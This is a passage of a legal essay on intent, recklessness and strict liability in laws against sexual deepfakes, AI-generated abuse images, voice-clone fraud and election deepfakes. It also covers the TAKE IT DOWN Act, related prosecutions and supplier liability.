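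A malice requirement would protect a defendant like Austin, who probably wanted to defend herself more than to humiliate anyone. But she could have made her point without the pictures, and the woman in them had done nothing to the relatives who received them. The Illinois court was right that Austin's motive does not change the wrong she did, although it should affect her sentence.

These rulings do not automatically cover deepfakes, because they rest on privacy and a fake reveals nothing private, since the body shown is not the woman's own. Supporters of deepfake laws can answer that the fake attributes a sexual act or a naked body to an identifiable person, who suffers much the same humiliation, and that viewers who believe it will treat her as though it were true. This is a good argument when viewers are deceived, but it is less clear that a court would accept it for an image that everyone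 knows is generated.

### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The first federal offense for sexual deepfakes of adults avoids that uncertainty by covering only deceptive ones. U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which became law on May 19, 2025, bans knowingly publishing certain intimate images online, including digital forgeries. It defines a *digital forgery* as an intimate image of an identifiable person, made by software, AI or other technological means, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of that person.

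The definition excludes obvious cartoons and crude composites. As with the federal definition for abuse images, a prominent "AI-generated" label might also exclude a lifelike image, although the woman shown may still be humiliated. Read literally, the American definition could even include a real photograph taken with a phone, since it is made by technological means and looks authentic. A court would be unlikely to read it that way, because Congress wrote a separate offense for authentic images.

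| | Genuine image of an adult | Forgery of an adult | Image of a minor, genuine or forged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consent or privacy | The publisher knew, or should have known, that she reasonably expected privacy | She did not consent to publication | Not an element |
| Harm | Intended or actual | Intended or actual | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify sexual desire |
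| Longest sentence for publishing | 2 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| Longest sentence for threatening to publish | 2 years | 18 months | 3 years if genuine, 30 months if forged |

For adults, the images must also not show something the person voluntarily exposed in public or commercially, or a matter of public concern.

Prosecutors can prove either intended harm or actual harm. If they cannot prove that a man who posted a fake nude of a coworker meant to hurt her, they can instead prove that the post did, including by damaging her reputation or finances or causing psychological harm. This addresses the Law Commission's concern about offenders who do it for a laugh. But it relies on proof of actual harm, a requirement the Commission rejected because the victim may have to describe her distress in court and answer questions about its cause, which she does not have to do under the base offense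 in England.

The harm alternative does not apply to images of minors, which can oddly make cases involving them harder to prove. In the example of the three classmates who share a fake of a 16-year-old girl, one wants to humiliate her, one shares it for a laugh and one thinks it is real. If she were 18 and the picture harmed her, prosecutors would not need to prove what any of them wanted. Because she is 16, they must prove a hostile or sexual purpose. If the picture is explicit enough, they could instead charge it as child pornography, which the Act excludes from its own offenses. The gap therefore matters mostly for nude images that do not meet the definition of child pornography.

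The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out that the Act does not define "knowingly" or "publish." A court might hold that sending a picture to one person is not publishing it, since "publish" ordinarily means to make something generally known. However, one federal court has treated direct messages on Twitter as publishing under a different section of the same statute. In the Law Commission's scheme, sharing includes showing the image to one person, even the person in it.

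### Prosecutions under the Act

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. On April 7, 2026, he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated images. He sent fake images of one of them to her coworkers and threatened to circulate others unless the women's mothers sent him nude pictures. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that in September a judge sentenced him to 15 years. Publishing forgeries of adults carries at most two years, so the other crimes account for most of the sentence.

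Strahler's intent was clear. The cases of two men charged by federal prosecutors in New York in May 2026 may better test the intent requirement. Beck writes in *Fake Images and Real Victims* that one allegedly posted AI-generated videos of politicians, actresses and musicians, and that the other, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly posted about 113 albums showing at least 50 women. The Texan allegedly advertised some of the women as people he knew. Either man could say that he wanted views and never thought about the women. Prosecutors would then have to prove harm instead of intent, with evidence for each woman they name. A celebrity who learned of a video only when the FBI called her could still testify to her distress, but the defense would dispute whether the publication had caused it.

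In June 2026 the government also used the Act to seize two websites that carried fakes of famous women. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries* described the operation as a way to uphold consent and human dignity.

No court appears to have ruled on whether the criminal provisions are constitutional. In April 2026, the New York Sun's *Federal Anti-Abuse Law Championed by Melania Trump Nabs First Convict* predicted a free-speech challenge. Much of the criticism concerns a separate rule that gives platforms 48 hours to remove reported images. *Memorandum TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, argues that the images have little if any expressive value and that the law is narrow. The exclusions for public concern and the requirement of harm make that a strong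 argument when the law is applied to publishing realistic fakes, though Strahler's guilty plea meant that his case did not test it.

In Australia, motive has affected the punishment rather than the conviction. William Hamish Yeates was the first person sentenced under the country's federal deepfake law, for making and distributing explicit AI images of a teenager. IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026) reports that the judge found "no malicious motive" and did not send him to prison. The offense requires that the accused knew the person did not consent, or was reckless about it, and it applies whether or not anyone used technology to create the material. Had the law required malice, Yeates would presumably have been acquitted.

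### Voice-clone fraud

Intent is easier to prove when a fake is used to take money. David Sanchez pretended to be the online streamer N3ON and persuaded the organizers of a cryptocurrency project that the streamer would promote it. He set up accounts and signed agreements in N3ON's name, and sent an AI-generated message in N3ON's voice. The organizers transferred about $260,000 in cryptocurrency. Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, and in November 2026 a judge sentenced him to 47 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026).

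Every step of that scheme is evidence of what Sanchez knew and intended. He could hardly have believed that the voice was N3ON's, because he was pretending to be N3ON. The payments went to accounts he controlled, and he then disguised where the money came from. Prosecutors also did not need to prove that the recording was synthetic. An impressionist who ran the same scheme would have been just as guilty, because fraud consists of lying to get somebody's property.

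An employee who plays the same kind of recording to a colleague, honestly believing that the boss left it, does not commit fraud, however much the company loses. Fraud law protects him without a special rule for deepfakes because he did not mean to deceive anyone. If someone was paid to pass on the message, prosecutors would look at how much he received and what he was told.

### Election deepfakes

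A political fake usually involves no payment, so there is much less evidence of the maker's intent, and courts are more suspicious of laws against it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The lead opinion distinguished fraud, in which a lie gains the speaker something of value, from lies that the government punishes merely for being false.

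Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged for thousands of New Hampshire voters to receive calls before the January 2024 primary in which a clone of President Biden's voice suggested they save their votes for November. New Hampshire prosecuted him for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Kramer admitted arranging the calls but said he had wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers also argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national party had refused to recognize it. Nobody disputed that the voice was fake, so the trial depended on his purpose and the status of the primary. A jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission had already fined him $6 million, a penalty that did not depend on a jury's view of his motives.

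California's 2024 law on political deepfakes allowed civil lawsuits over deceptive content about candidates. It required malice, defined as knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. In a case brought by a man who makes parody videos, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law within weeks and ruled against it in August 2025. The malice requirement was not enough to save the law, which could also reach satire and left judges to decide which political speech was deceptive.

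Minnesota makes it a crime to spread a deepfake shortly before an election to hurt a candidate or influence the result, if the person knows it is a deepfake or recklessly disregards the possibility that it is. In January 2025 a federal judge declined to block the law, which had been challenged by a maker of parody videos and a state legislator. She found that the law did not cover the parody maker's labeled videos and that the legislator had waited too long to sue. She did not rule that the law is constitutional. The social network X filed its own challenge that April.

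In laws on election deepfakes, the intent requirement excludes few people, because almost everyone who posts about a candidate wants to influence the election. Knowing that the content is fake distinguishes a liar from an ordinary supporter.

### Sharing a fake in the belief that it is genuine

Suppose a student receives a fake sexual video of a classmate, believes it is a real recording that somebody leaked, and posts it. He is guilty under the English sharing offense because he knew she had not agreed. His mistake is no excuse, since sharing a real recording without her agreement is also a crime.

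Someone who publishes a fake intimate video believing it is real may not be guilty under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, depending on what "knowingly" covers. If he must know that the video is a forgery, he is not guilty of the forgery offense, and the offense for genuine images may not apply to a fake. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the Act's two terms for images overlap, so a court could still apply the offense for genuine images. The Act does not mention attempts, and no general federal law makes attempts a crime.

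The better reading, at least if the classmate is an adult, is that the defendant has to know only that the video shows her in an intimate way. Under *X-Citement Video*, the knowledge requirement applies to the facts that separate innocent conduct from criminal conduct. Whether the video is fake is not one of those facts, because publishing a genuine intimate recording without consent is also a crime. No court seems to have decided this question yet.

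For a political video, mistaking a deepfake for a real recording should excuse the person who shares it. Someone who posts what he believes is a real recording of a mayor accepting a bribe is trying to tell people something true and important. Punishing him would discourage people from sharing real evidence of corruption.

| What the person who shares a fake thinks | English intimate-image offense | US offense for forgeries of adults | Fraud | Minnesota election law |
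| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He is sure it is genuine | Guilty if he has no reasonable belief in consent | Unsettled | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| He realizes it may well be fake and shares it anyway | The same | Unsettled | Perhaps guilty, if he used it to get money | Guilty, if he wanted to affect the election |
| He knows it is fake | The same | Guilty, if the other elements are present | Guilty, if he meant to cheat someone | Guilty, if he wanted to affect the election |

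In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the state must prove recklessness to convict someone for making threats. Billy Counterman had sent a Colorado singer hundreds of Facebook messages over two years, and she became too frightened to perform as usual. A jury convicted him of stalking after finding that a reasonable person would have seen the messages as threats. The Court overturned the decision upholding his conviction because the state had not proved that he understood this himself. The First Amendment does not protect threats, but people who are afraid of being misunderstood may keep quiet about lawful things. The Court therefore required proof that he was aware others could regard his messages as threats of violence and sent them anyway, but not that he meant to frighten her.

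Defense lawyers can use *Counterman* against the harm alternative in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which does not mention awareness that harm was likely, and against the Illinois and Minnesota laws, under which it is enough that the accused *should have known* about the lack of consent. Prosecutors can reply that the reason for the rule is much weaker here, because fear of a threat prosecution may lead people to soften an angry political post, while fear of these laws will make them hesitate before posting a naked picture of somebody. Courts could avoid the dispute by requiring recklessness about consent, which would excuse only people who never realized that the person might object.

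Recklessness about whether a video is fake becomes harder to apply as generators improve. Everybody now knows that any video might be generated, so in a loose sense everyone who shares one consciously takes a risk. On that reading, a skeptical person would be easier to convict than a gullible one, which is backwards. The Supreme Court's test for defaming public figures is better, because *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) requires that the speaker had serious doubts about the particular statement. Someone who posts a clip after being told that it has no traceable source, or after reading a correction, meets that test, but someone who knows only that deepfakes exist does not.

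Recklessness could also be used against the man who suspects that his downloaded image shows a real child. Federal law requires him to know it, but Congress chose that standard. In *Osborne*, the Supreme Court accepted an Ohio possession law for which recklessness was enough. Congress could therefore make it a crime to possess an image of a real child while consciously ignoring a serious risk that she is real. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the child is real, but they would no longer have to prove that he knew this when he could not tell from the image.

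## Strict liability and who should bear the risk of error

If even recklessness is too hard to prove, a legislature can impose strict liability, which requires no mental state for an element of the offense. A man who downloads a photograph of real abuse would then be guilty even if he had good reason to think that a computer had made it. Strict liability makes the accused bear the risk of the honest mistakes that people will make about images.

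An offense can impose strict liability for one element and require intent for the rest. Sistare (2020), in *On the Use of Strict Liability in the Criminal Law*, notes that strict liability offenses differ in which element is strict. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Interactive key cases* describes a Hong Kong building that collapsed after its builders departed from the plans. The builders were charged with making a material departure. The Privy Council, then Hong Kong's final court of appeal, held that prosecutors did not have to prove the builders knew the change was material. Liability was strict for whether the change was material, but not for the departure itself.

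A law on sexual images could be strict about several different things, and each choice would expose different people to conviction.

| What prosecutors no longer have to prove the accused knew | Who could newly be convicted |
| --- | --- |
| That he had the file | Someone whose phone saved a picture he never saw |
| That the file was sexual and showed a child | Someone who stored a friend's backup drive without opening it |
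| That the child was real | Someone who thought the image was generated |
| That the adult shown had not consented | Someone who reasonably took a leaked video for a commercial film |

### Food, drugs and the age of a victim

American courts accept strict liability most readily for products that can hurt the public. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), the Supreme Court allowed a prosecution for selling narcotics without the required paperwork, although the government had not alleged that the sellers knew the drugs were narcotics. The sellers did have to know that they were selling drugs. The Court explained in *Staples v. United States* (1994) that someone who handles a dangerous product should expect strict regulation and find out what the rules require. It added that someone who ships acid in the honest belief that it is distilled water would probably not be guilty even of a strict liability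 offense.

In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning to the head of a company that had shipped mislabeled and adulterated drugs. The Court considered it again in *United States v. Park* (1975), which involved a much larger business. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 36,000 employees and 874 stores. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, a year after the government had warned him about similar conditions in Philadelphia. Park said he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates. A jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

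The Court upheld the conviction because Park had voluntarily taken a job with power over the warehouse. But it said the law does not require what is "objectively impossible." If an executive offers evidence that he was powerless to prevent a violation, the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he could have prevented it. Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented because of the jury instructions, observed that the majority was using the language of negligence. He was right, so the food cases support strict liability less strongly than their reputation suggests.

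Many American states also apply strict liability to the victim's age in some sexual offenses. An adult who has sex with a child of 12 is guilty even if he thought she was 16, although he must have intended the sexual act. In *X-Citement Video*, Chief Justice Rehnquist explained that the rule for films was different because the adult in these cases meets the child and can reasonably be expected to find out her age, but a person who receives a film cannot question the performer. Producers can check performers' ages, so he thought it made sense to "impose the risk of error on producers." Strict liability does not always mean a light sentence, since producers of CSAM face at least 15 years in federal prison.

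Someone who downloads a realistic image is in the same position as someone who receives a film, but has even less information, because there may be no real performer.

### Where courts refuse it

The defendant in *Morissette v. United States* (1952) collected old bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them for scrap, thinking the government had abandoned them. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction because the jury had not been allowed to consider whether he meant to steal. Justice Robert Jackson compared the link between blame and intention to a child's excuse, "But I didn't mean to." Theft had long required intent, and Congress had not clearly removed that requirement.

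In *Staples*, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove a gun owner knew his rifle could fire automatically. Someone had modified Harold Staples's rifle to do so, and federal law required him to register it as a machine gun or face up to ten years in prison. He said it had never fired automatically for him, but the trial judge told jurors it was enough that he knew he had a dangerous device likely to be regulated. Justice Thomas, writing for the Court, noted that about half of American homes had a gun, and that an owner might have inherited one without knowing it had been altered or had worn down into an automatic. He took the long sentence as a further sign that Congress had not meant to punish people who did not know what their guns could do.

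*Morissette* and *Staples* interpret statutes, and Thomas said Congress could remove the mental-state requirement by saying so. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. California* (1959) set a constitutional limit. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Smith v. California*, Los Angeles bookseller Eleazer Smith was sentenced to 30 days in jail over an obscene novel he had not read. The city compared its ordinance to food laws. Justice William Brennan replied that the Constitution lets a state make grocers "the strictest censors of their merchandise," but not booksellers. A bookseller who can go to jail for any book on his shelves will stock only those he has inspected, and the public will lose lawful books along with obscene ones.

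In *Ferber*, the Supreme Court extended this limit to CSAM, saying that a defendant must have some knowledge to be criminally responsible. American legislators therefore cannot impose strict liability for possession over what the file contains. It is less clear whether they can impose it over whether the child is real, as the Senate Judiciary Committee wanted in 2003.

English judges rely instead on a presumption that Parliament did not mean to punish blameless people. Stephanie Sweet, a teacher, let rooms in a farmhouse near Oxford and visited mainly to collect rent and letters. Police found cannabis there, and magistrates fined her £25 for being concerned in managing premises used for smoking it, although everyone accepted that she had not known. The House of Lords quashed her conviction in *Sweet v Parsley* (1969). Lord Reid doubted that the public interest requires stopping an innocent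 person from proving her innocence "in order that fewer guilty men may escape," in a passage reprinted in *Mens Rea essential element of statutory Offence*.

In *B. (A Minor) v DPP* (2000), the House of Lords applied the presumption to age. A 15-year-old boy had made sexual requests to a 13-year-old girl on a bus, and said he believed she was at least 14, the age at which the offense no longer applied. Lord Nicholls considered three rules: the boy's belief could be irrelevant, it could excuse him only if it was reasonable, or it could excuse him if it was honest, even if unreasonable. The statute did not mention mistakes about age, and the judges held that an honest belief was enough. Under the law Parliament passed in 2003, an adult's belief that a child of 13 to 15 was at least 16 must be reasonable to excuse him, and no belief about age excuses him if the child was under 13.

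### Canada's due-diligence defense

Canada has turned a compromise similar to the reasonable-belief rule into a general class of offense. Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, hired a company to dispose of its garbage. The company buried freshwater springs beside a creek and piled garbage on top, to within 20 feet of the water, which polluted the creek. Ontario convicted the company and also charged the city, which said it had nothing to do with running the site.

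In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), Justice Brian Dickson complained that courts had treated full proof of a guilty mind and no inquiry into fault as the only options. He recognized three classes of offense.

| Class | What the prosecution proves | How the accused can escape | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True crimes | The act, and intent, knowledge, recklessness or willful blindness | By raising a reasonable doubt about any of these | Theft |
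| Strict liability | The act | By proving that he probably took all reasonable care, or made a reasonable mistake about the facts | Pollution |
| Absolute liability | The act | Not by showing that he was blameless | Speeding, as Ontario's Court of Appeal had ruled |

Canadian lawyers therefore use "strict liability" for an offense with a defense of due diligence, and "absolute liability" for what Americans usually call strict liability. In the speeding case, a driver had relied on a speedometer that turned out to be faulty. That would have been a good defense to a strict liability offense, but the court restored his conviction because it treated speeding as an absolute liability offense. In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada held that combining absolute liability with possible imprisonment violates the Charter of Rights.

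Dickson ordered a new trial so the city could try to show it had taken care. He thought this burden fair because a business knows what precautions it took and the prosecution usually does not. But he limited the rule to regulatory offenses and insisted that true crimes still require proof of a guilty mind, and possessing CSAM is plainly a true crime.

### Hard proof, grave harm and extra care

Supporters of strict liability usually argue first that knowledge is hard to prove. An accused person can always deny knowing something, and trials over what he was thinking are slow. The US government made this argument in *Staples*, and Thomas answered that jurors can infer knowledge from circumstances, since anyone who fires an automatic rifle will notice how it fires. The Court reasoned the same way about booksellers in *Smith*. Such inferences are weaker for synthetic images, because most of the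 circumstances that showed what Marchand knew in 2004 would reveal little about what a man who downloaded a file this year knew.

Strict liability relieves prosecutors of proving that the accused knew a fact, but they must still prove the fact. Suppose 300 people have images of real abuse, and prosecutors can prove in 120 cases that the child is real. In 90 of those cases, they can also prove that the accused knew it. If they no longer have to prove knowledge, they can convict the other 30. They still cannot convict the remaining 180, because they cannot prove that the child is real. And if ten of the 30 honestly believed their images were generated, convicting the 20 who are lying also means convicting those ten.

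Trials might not reveal which defendants were honest, because about 95% of American prosecutions end in plea bargains, as Larkin notes in *Strict Liability Offenses, Incarceration, and the Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause*. If a defendant's state of mind is irrelevant to guilt, he has little to argue about except the sentence, so he has more reason to plead guilty.

The second premise is that the harm is grave enough to justify some injustice to defendants. The best reply, from Dickson's opinion, is that society has an interest in preventing every serious crime and still requires proof of a guilty mind for murder. Graver harm also brings longer sentences, which make a wrongful conviction worse. Bradley (2012), in *Retribution and Overcriminalization*, argues that deterrence cannot justify punishing somebody who has done nothing wrong. Even someone who does not accept his whole theory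 of punishment can think that ten years in prison and a place on the sex offender register require some fault.

Larkin would accept fines, which people treat much like a tax, for strict liability offenses, but thinks imprisoning someone for one should count as cruel and unusual punishment. The Model Penal Code similarly disfavors these offenses, according to Open Casebook's *Strict Liability*, and allows only a narrow exception, mainly for violations that do not carry imprisonment. American courts have not gone so far. Two executives of an egg company were each sentenced to three months in prison after their eggs spread salmonella, and the Supreme Court declined to hear their case in 2017.

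Finally, supporters argue that people take more care when no excuse will help them. This is plausible for a food company, but there is little evidence for it. Serota (2023), in *Strict Liability Abolition*, finds no evidence that removing mental elements reduces crime, and Destéfanis, in *Should Criminal Law Only Prevent Risks?*, says that no statistics show strict liability has made people more careful. Dickson asked why someone who already takes every reasonable precaution would take more, knowing that the extra precautions would not help him in court either.

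The argument for strict liability fails for people who cannot find out that they are committing an offense. In *Lim Chin Aik v The Queen* (1963), a man was convicted of remaining in Singapore in breach of an order that nobody had published or shown to him. The Privy Council quashed the conviction, reasoning that strict liability makes sense only if the accused could have done something to help ensure that the law was obeyed. Otherwise, the judges said, it merely finds a "luckless victim."

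Supporters' strongest argument for strict liability here is that people who cannot check an image can still avoid it, and that giving up lifelike sexual images of children is hardly a sacrifice. Its weakness is that people also avoid lawful material they might confuse with the forbidden kind. Someone who could go to prison if a performer in an adult film turned out to be 17 might avoid every film with a young-looking adult. The loss would be much greater if strict liability covered political recordings, because careful people would stop sharing real ones too.

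### What four people could have checked

The maker of a synthetic image chooses the request and can look at the result. He can delete a picture that came out younger or more sexual than he intended. He can also notice if a seller advertises that its generator was trained on real children. A law that held him responsible for the content of images he kept after looking at them would rarely punish an honest person. Holding him strictly liable for everything the program produced could do so more easily, since he may have requested 200 pictures and opened three.

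A person who generates an image of an invented child has no good way to check whether the face belongs to a real one, because he cannot compare it with the face of every child in the world. A resemblance may not be a coincidence if offenders trained the generator on pictures of known victims. If the offense of making an altered image of an identifiable child imposed strict liability as to the child's identity, he could be convicted because the invented child looked like a stranger. A man who uploaded a real child's school photograph would be guilty under any sensible rule, because he knew whose photograph it was.

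The company that supplies the generator can check the most. It can compare its training data with lists of known abuse files, test what the system will produce, block requests and outputs, and keep records that help identify users who get past the filters. Amazon's 1.1 million reports to NCMEC show that a company can search training data for known material at scale. A supplier cannot stop every misuse, and it cannot control later changes to a model it has released for anyone to download.

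The law can also hinder the most useful check, which is to ask a model for abuse images and see whether its safeguards work. A company that tests its own model this way may commit a crime if the model complies. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorized testers do this. A legislature that punishes suppliers for what their systems can produce should first make it legal for them to run such tests.

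Someone who forwards a file can ask where it came from, look for a label or an earlier copy, and run it through a detector, but none of these checks is reliable. If half the pictures they receive are fake, about three in ten of those that pass the best detector Yu and colleagues tested will still be fake. Under strict liability, sharing one of those fakes would be a crime even if the person had made every check, and detectors will not change that soon.

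A person who receives a stranger's nude picture can always decline to forward it, and society loses nothing if he does. The English rule that requires a *reasonable* belief in her consent is therefore fair to him. Strict liability on consent would additionally convict only people who had good grounds for their belief, and they are the ones who least deserve punishment.

A person who is sent a file unasked cannot check it before it arrives. A messaging app may save a picture to his phone while he sleeps. US federal law gives him a defense if he had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. English law gives him one if he did not ask for the image and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if he had not seen it and had no cause to suspect what it was. He must prove these defenses, but they depend on what he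 did or knew.

Even these rules can be hard on people. In 2019 a London jury convicted a senior police officer of possessing an abuse video that her sister had sent her, unasked, on WhatsApp because she wanted the man in it caught. Prosecutors accepted that the officer had not played the video, but argued that she must have realized what it was and should have reported it. The judge sentenced her to 200 hours of unpaid work. Under strict liability, she would have been guilty as soon as the message arrived, even if she had then reported it.

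### Civil liability for companies that supply generators

The objections to strict liability are weakest when it applies to the company, especially if the consequence is financial. Paying compensation doesn't require branding anyone a criminal, and the money goes to the person who was hurt. The company can also insure itself or spread the cost across its customers.

Suppose people use a company's generator to make 100 fake nude images a year, each causing $20,000 of harm. One filter would cost $300,000 a year and stop 60 of them, preventing $1.2 million of harm. A second would cost $500,000 and stop ten more, preventing $200,000. If the company has to pay for all the harm, it will install only the first filter, without a court telling it to, and pay $800,000 to the people in the remaining 40 images. If it were liable only for carelessness, it would install the same filter and pay them nothing.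 Strict liability therefore changes who bears the harm that reasonable care fails to prevent, but not how much care this company takes.

One objection to holding the company liable is that the user did the wrong. Carmakers do not compensate robbery victims when the robber escapes by car, and a general-purpose generator has many more lawful users than abusive ones. The objection is much less persuasive for an app whose main purpose is to undress people in photographs, because nearly every use the company profits from is a wrong to someone.

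Recent laws and proposals mostly stop short of full strict liability.

| Law or proposal | Who is responsible | What makes them responsible | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Product Liability Directive, for products marketed after December 9, 2026 | Makers of software, including AI systems | The product was defective and caused the harm, whether or not the maker was careless | Compensation |
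| Minnesota bill on "nudification" services, introduced in 2025 | Operators of the services | They let people in the state use the service | Civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each use |
| California's AB 621, passed in 2025 | Companies that help sexual deepfake services to operate | They helped knowingly or recklessly, which the law presumes if they carry on for 30 days after receiving evidence | Damages and civil penalties |
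| TAKE IT DOWN Act, platform rules in force since May 2026 | Platforms that host users' content | They failed to remove a reported image within 48 hours | Enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission |
| UK offense for intimate-image generators, in force since June 2026 | People who make or supply the tool | They cannot prove that they took all reasonable steps | Up to 3 years in prison |

The Minnesota bill comes closest to pure strict liability, because the operator's knowledge of a particular image would not matter. It is also the narrowest, since it covers only services built for a harmful use. The British provision is the only criminal offense in the table. It resembles Canada's middle class of offenses in allowing a due-diligence defense. That standard is reasonable for a supplier that can document its precautions, but three years in prison is a severe penalty for someone who simply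 failed to prove them.

The European directive covers the widest range of products but requires a defect, meaning that the product was not as safe as the public is entitled to expect. Courts take foreseeable misuse into account. They can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This shifts the difficulty of proof onto the company, much as a presumption does to a criminal defendant, but the company has the technical records and nobody's liberty is at stake. The directive allows compensation for psychological harm only if it is medically recognized, so a woman humiliated by a fake may receive no compensation.

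In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product-liability claim against developers of AI systems. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, only prevents companies from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously. The EU adopted the directive, but in 2025 the European Commission announced that it was withdrawing a separate proposal to make it easier to prove that an AI company was at fault.

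Civil strict liability can still discourage lawful speech. A company that pays damages for every harmful picture but earns little from each lawful one may refuse to generate any nudity, including medical illustrations and art, much as Brennan's bookseller would clear his shelves. Legislators can limit this effect by applying strict liability only to services designed for abuse and requiring proof of a defect or carelessness for general-purpose ones.

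Financial liability also deters only companies that have assets and that a court can reach. Many undressing apps operate anonymously or from abroad. The European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not cover some of the generators that people run on their own computers, where no company can filter the requests.
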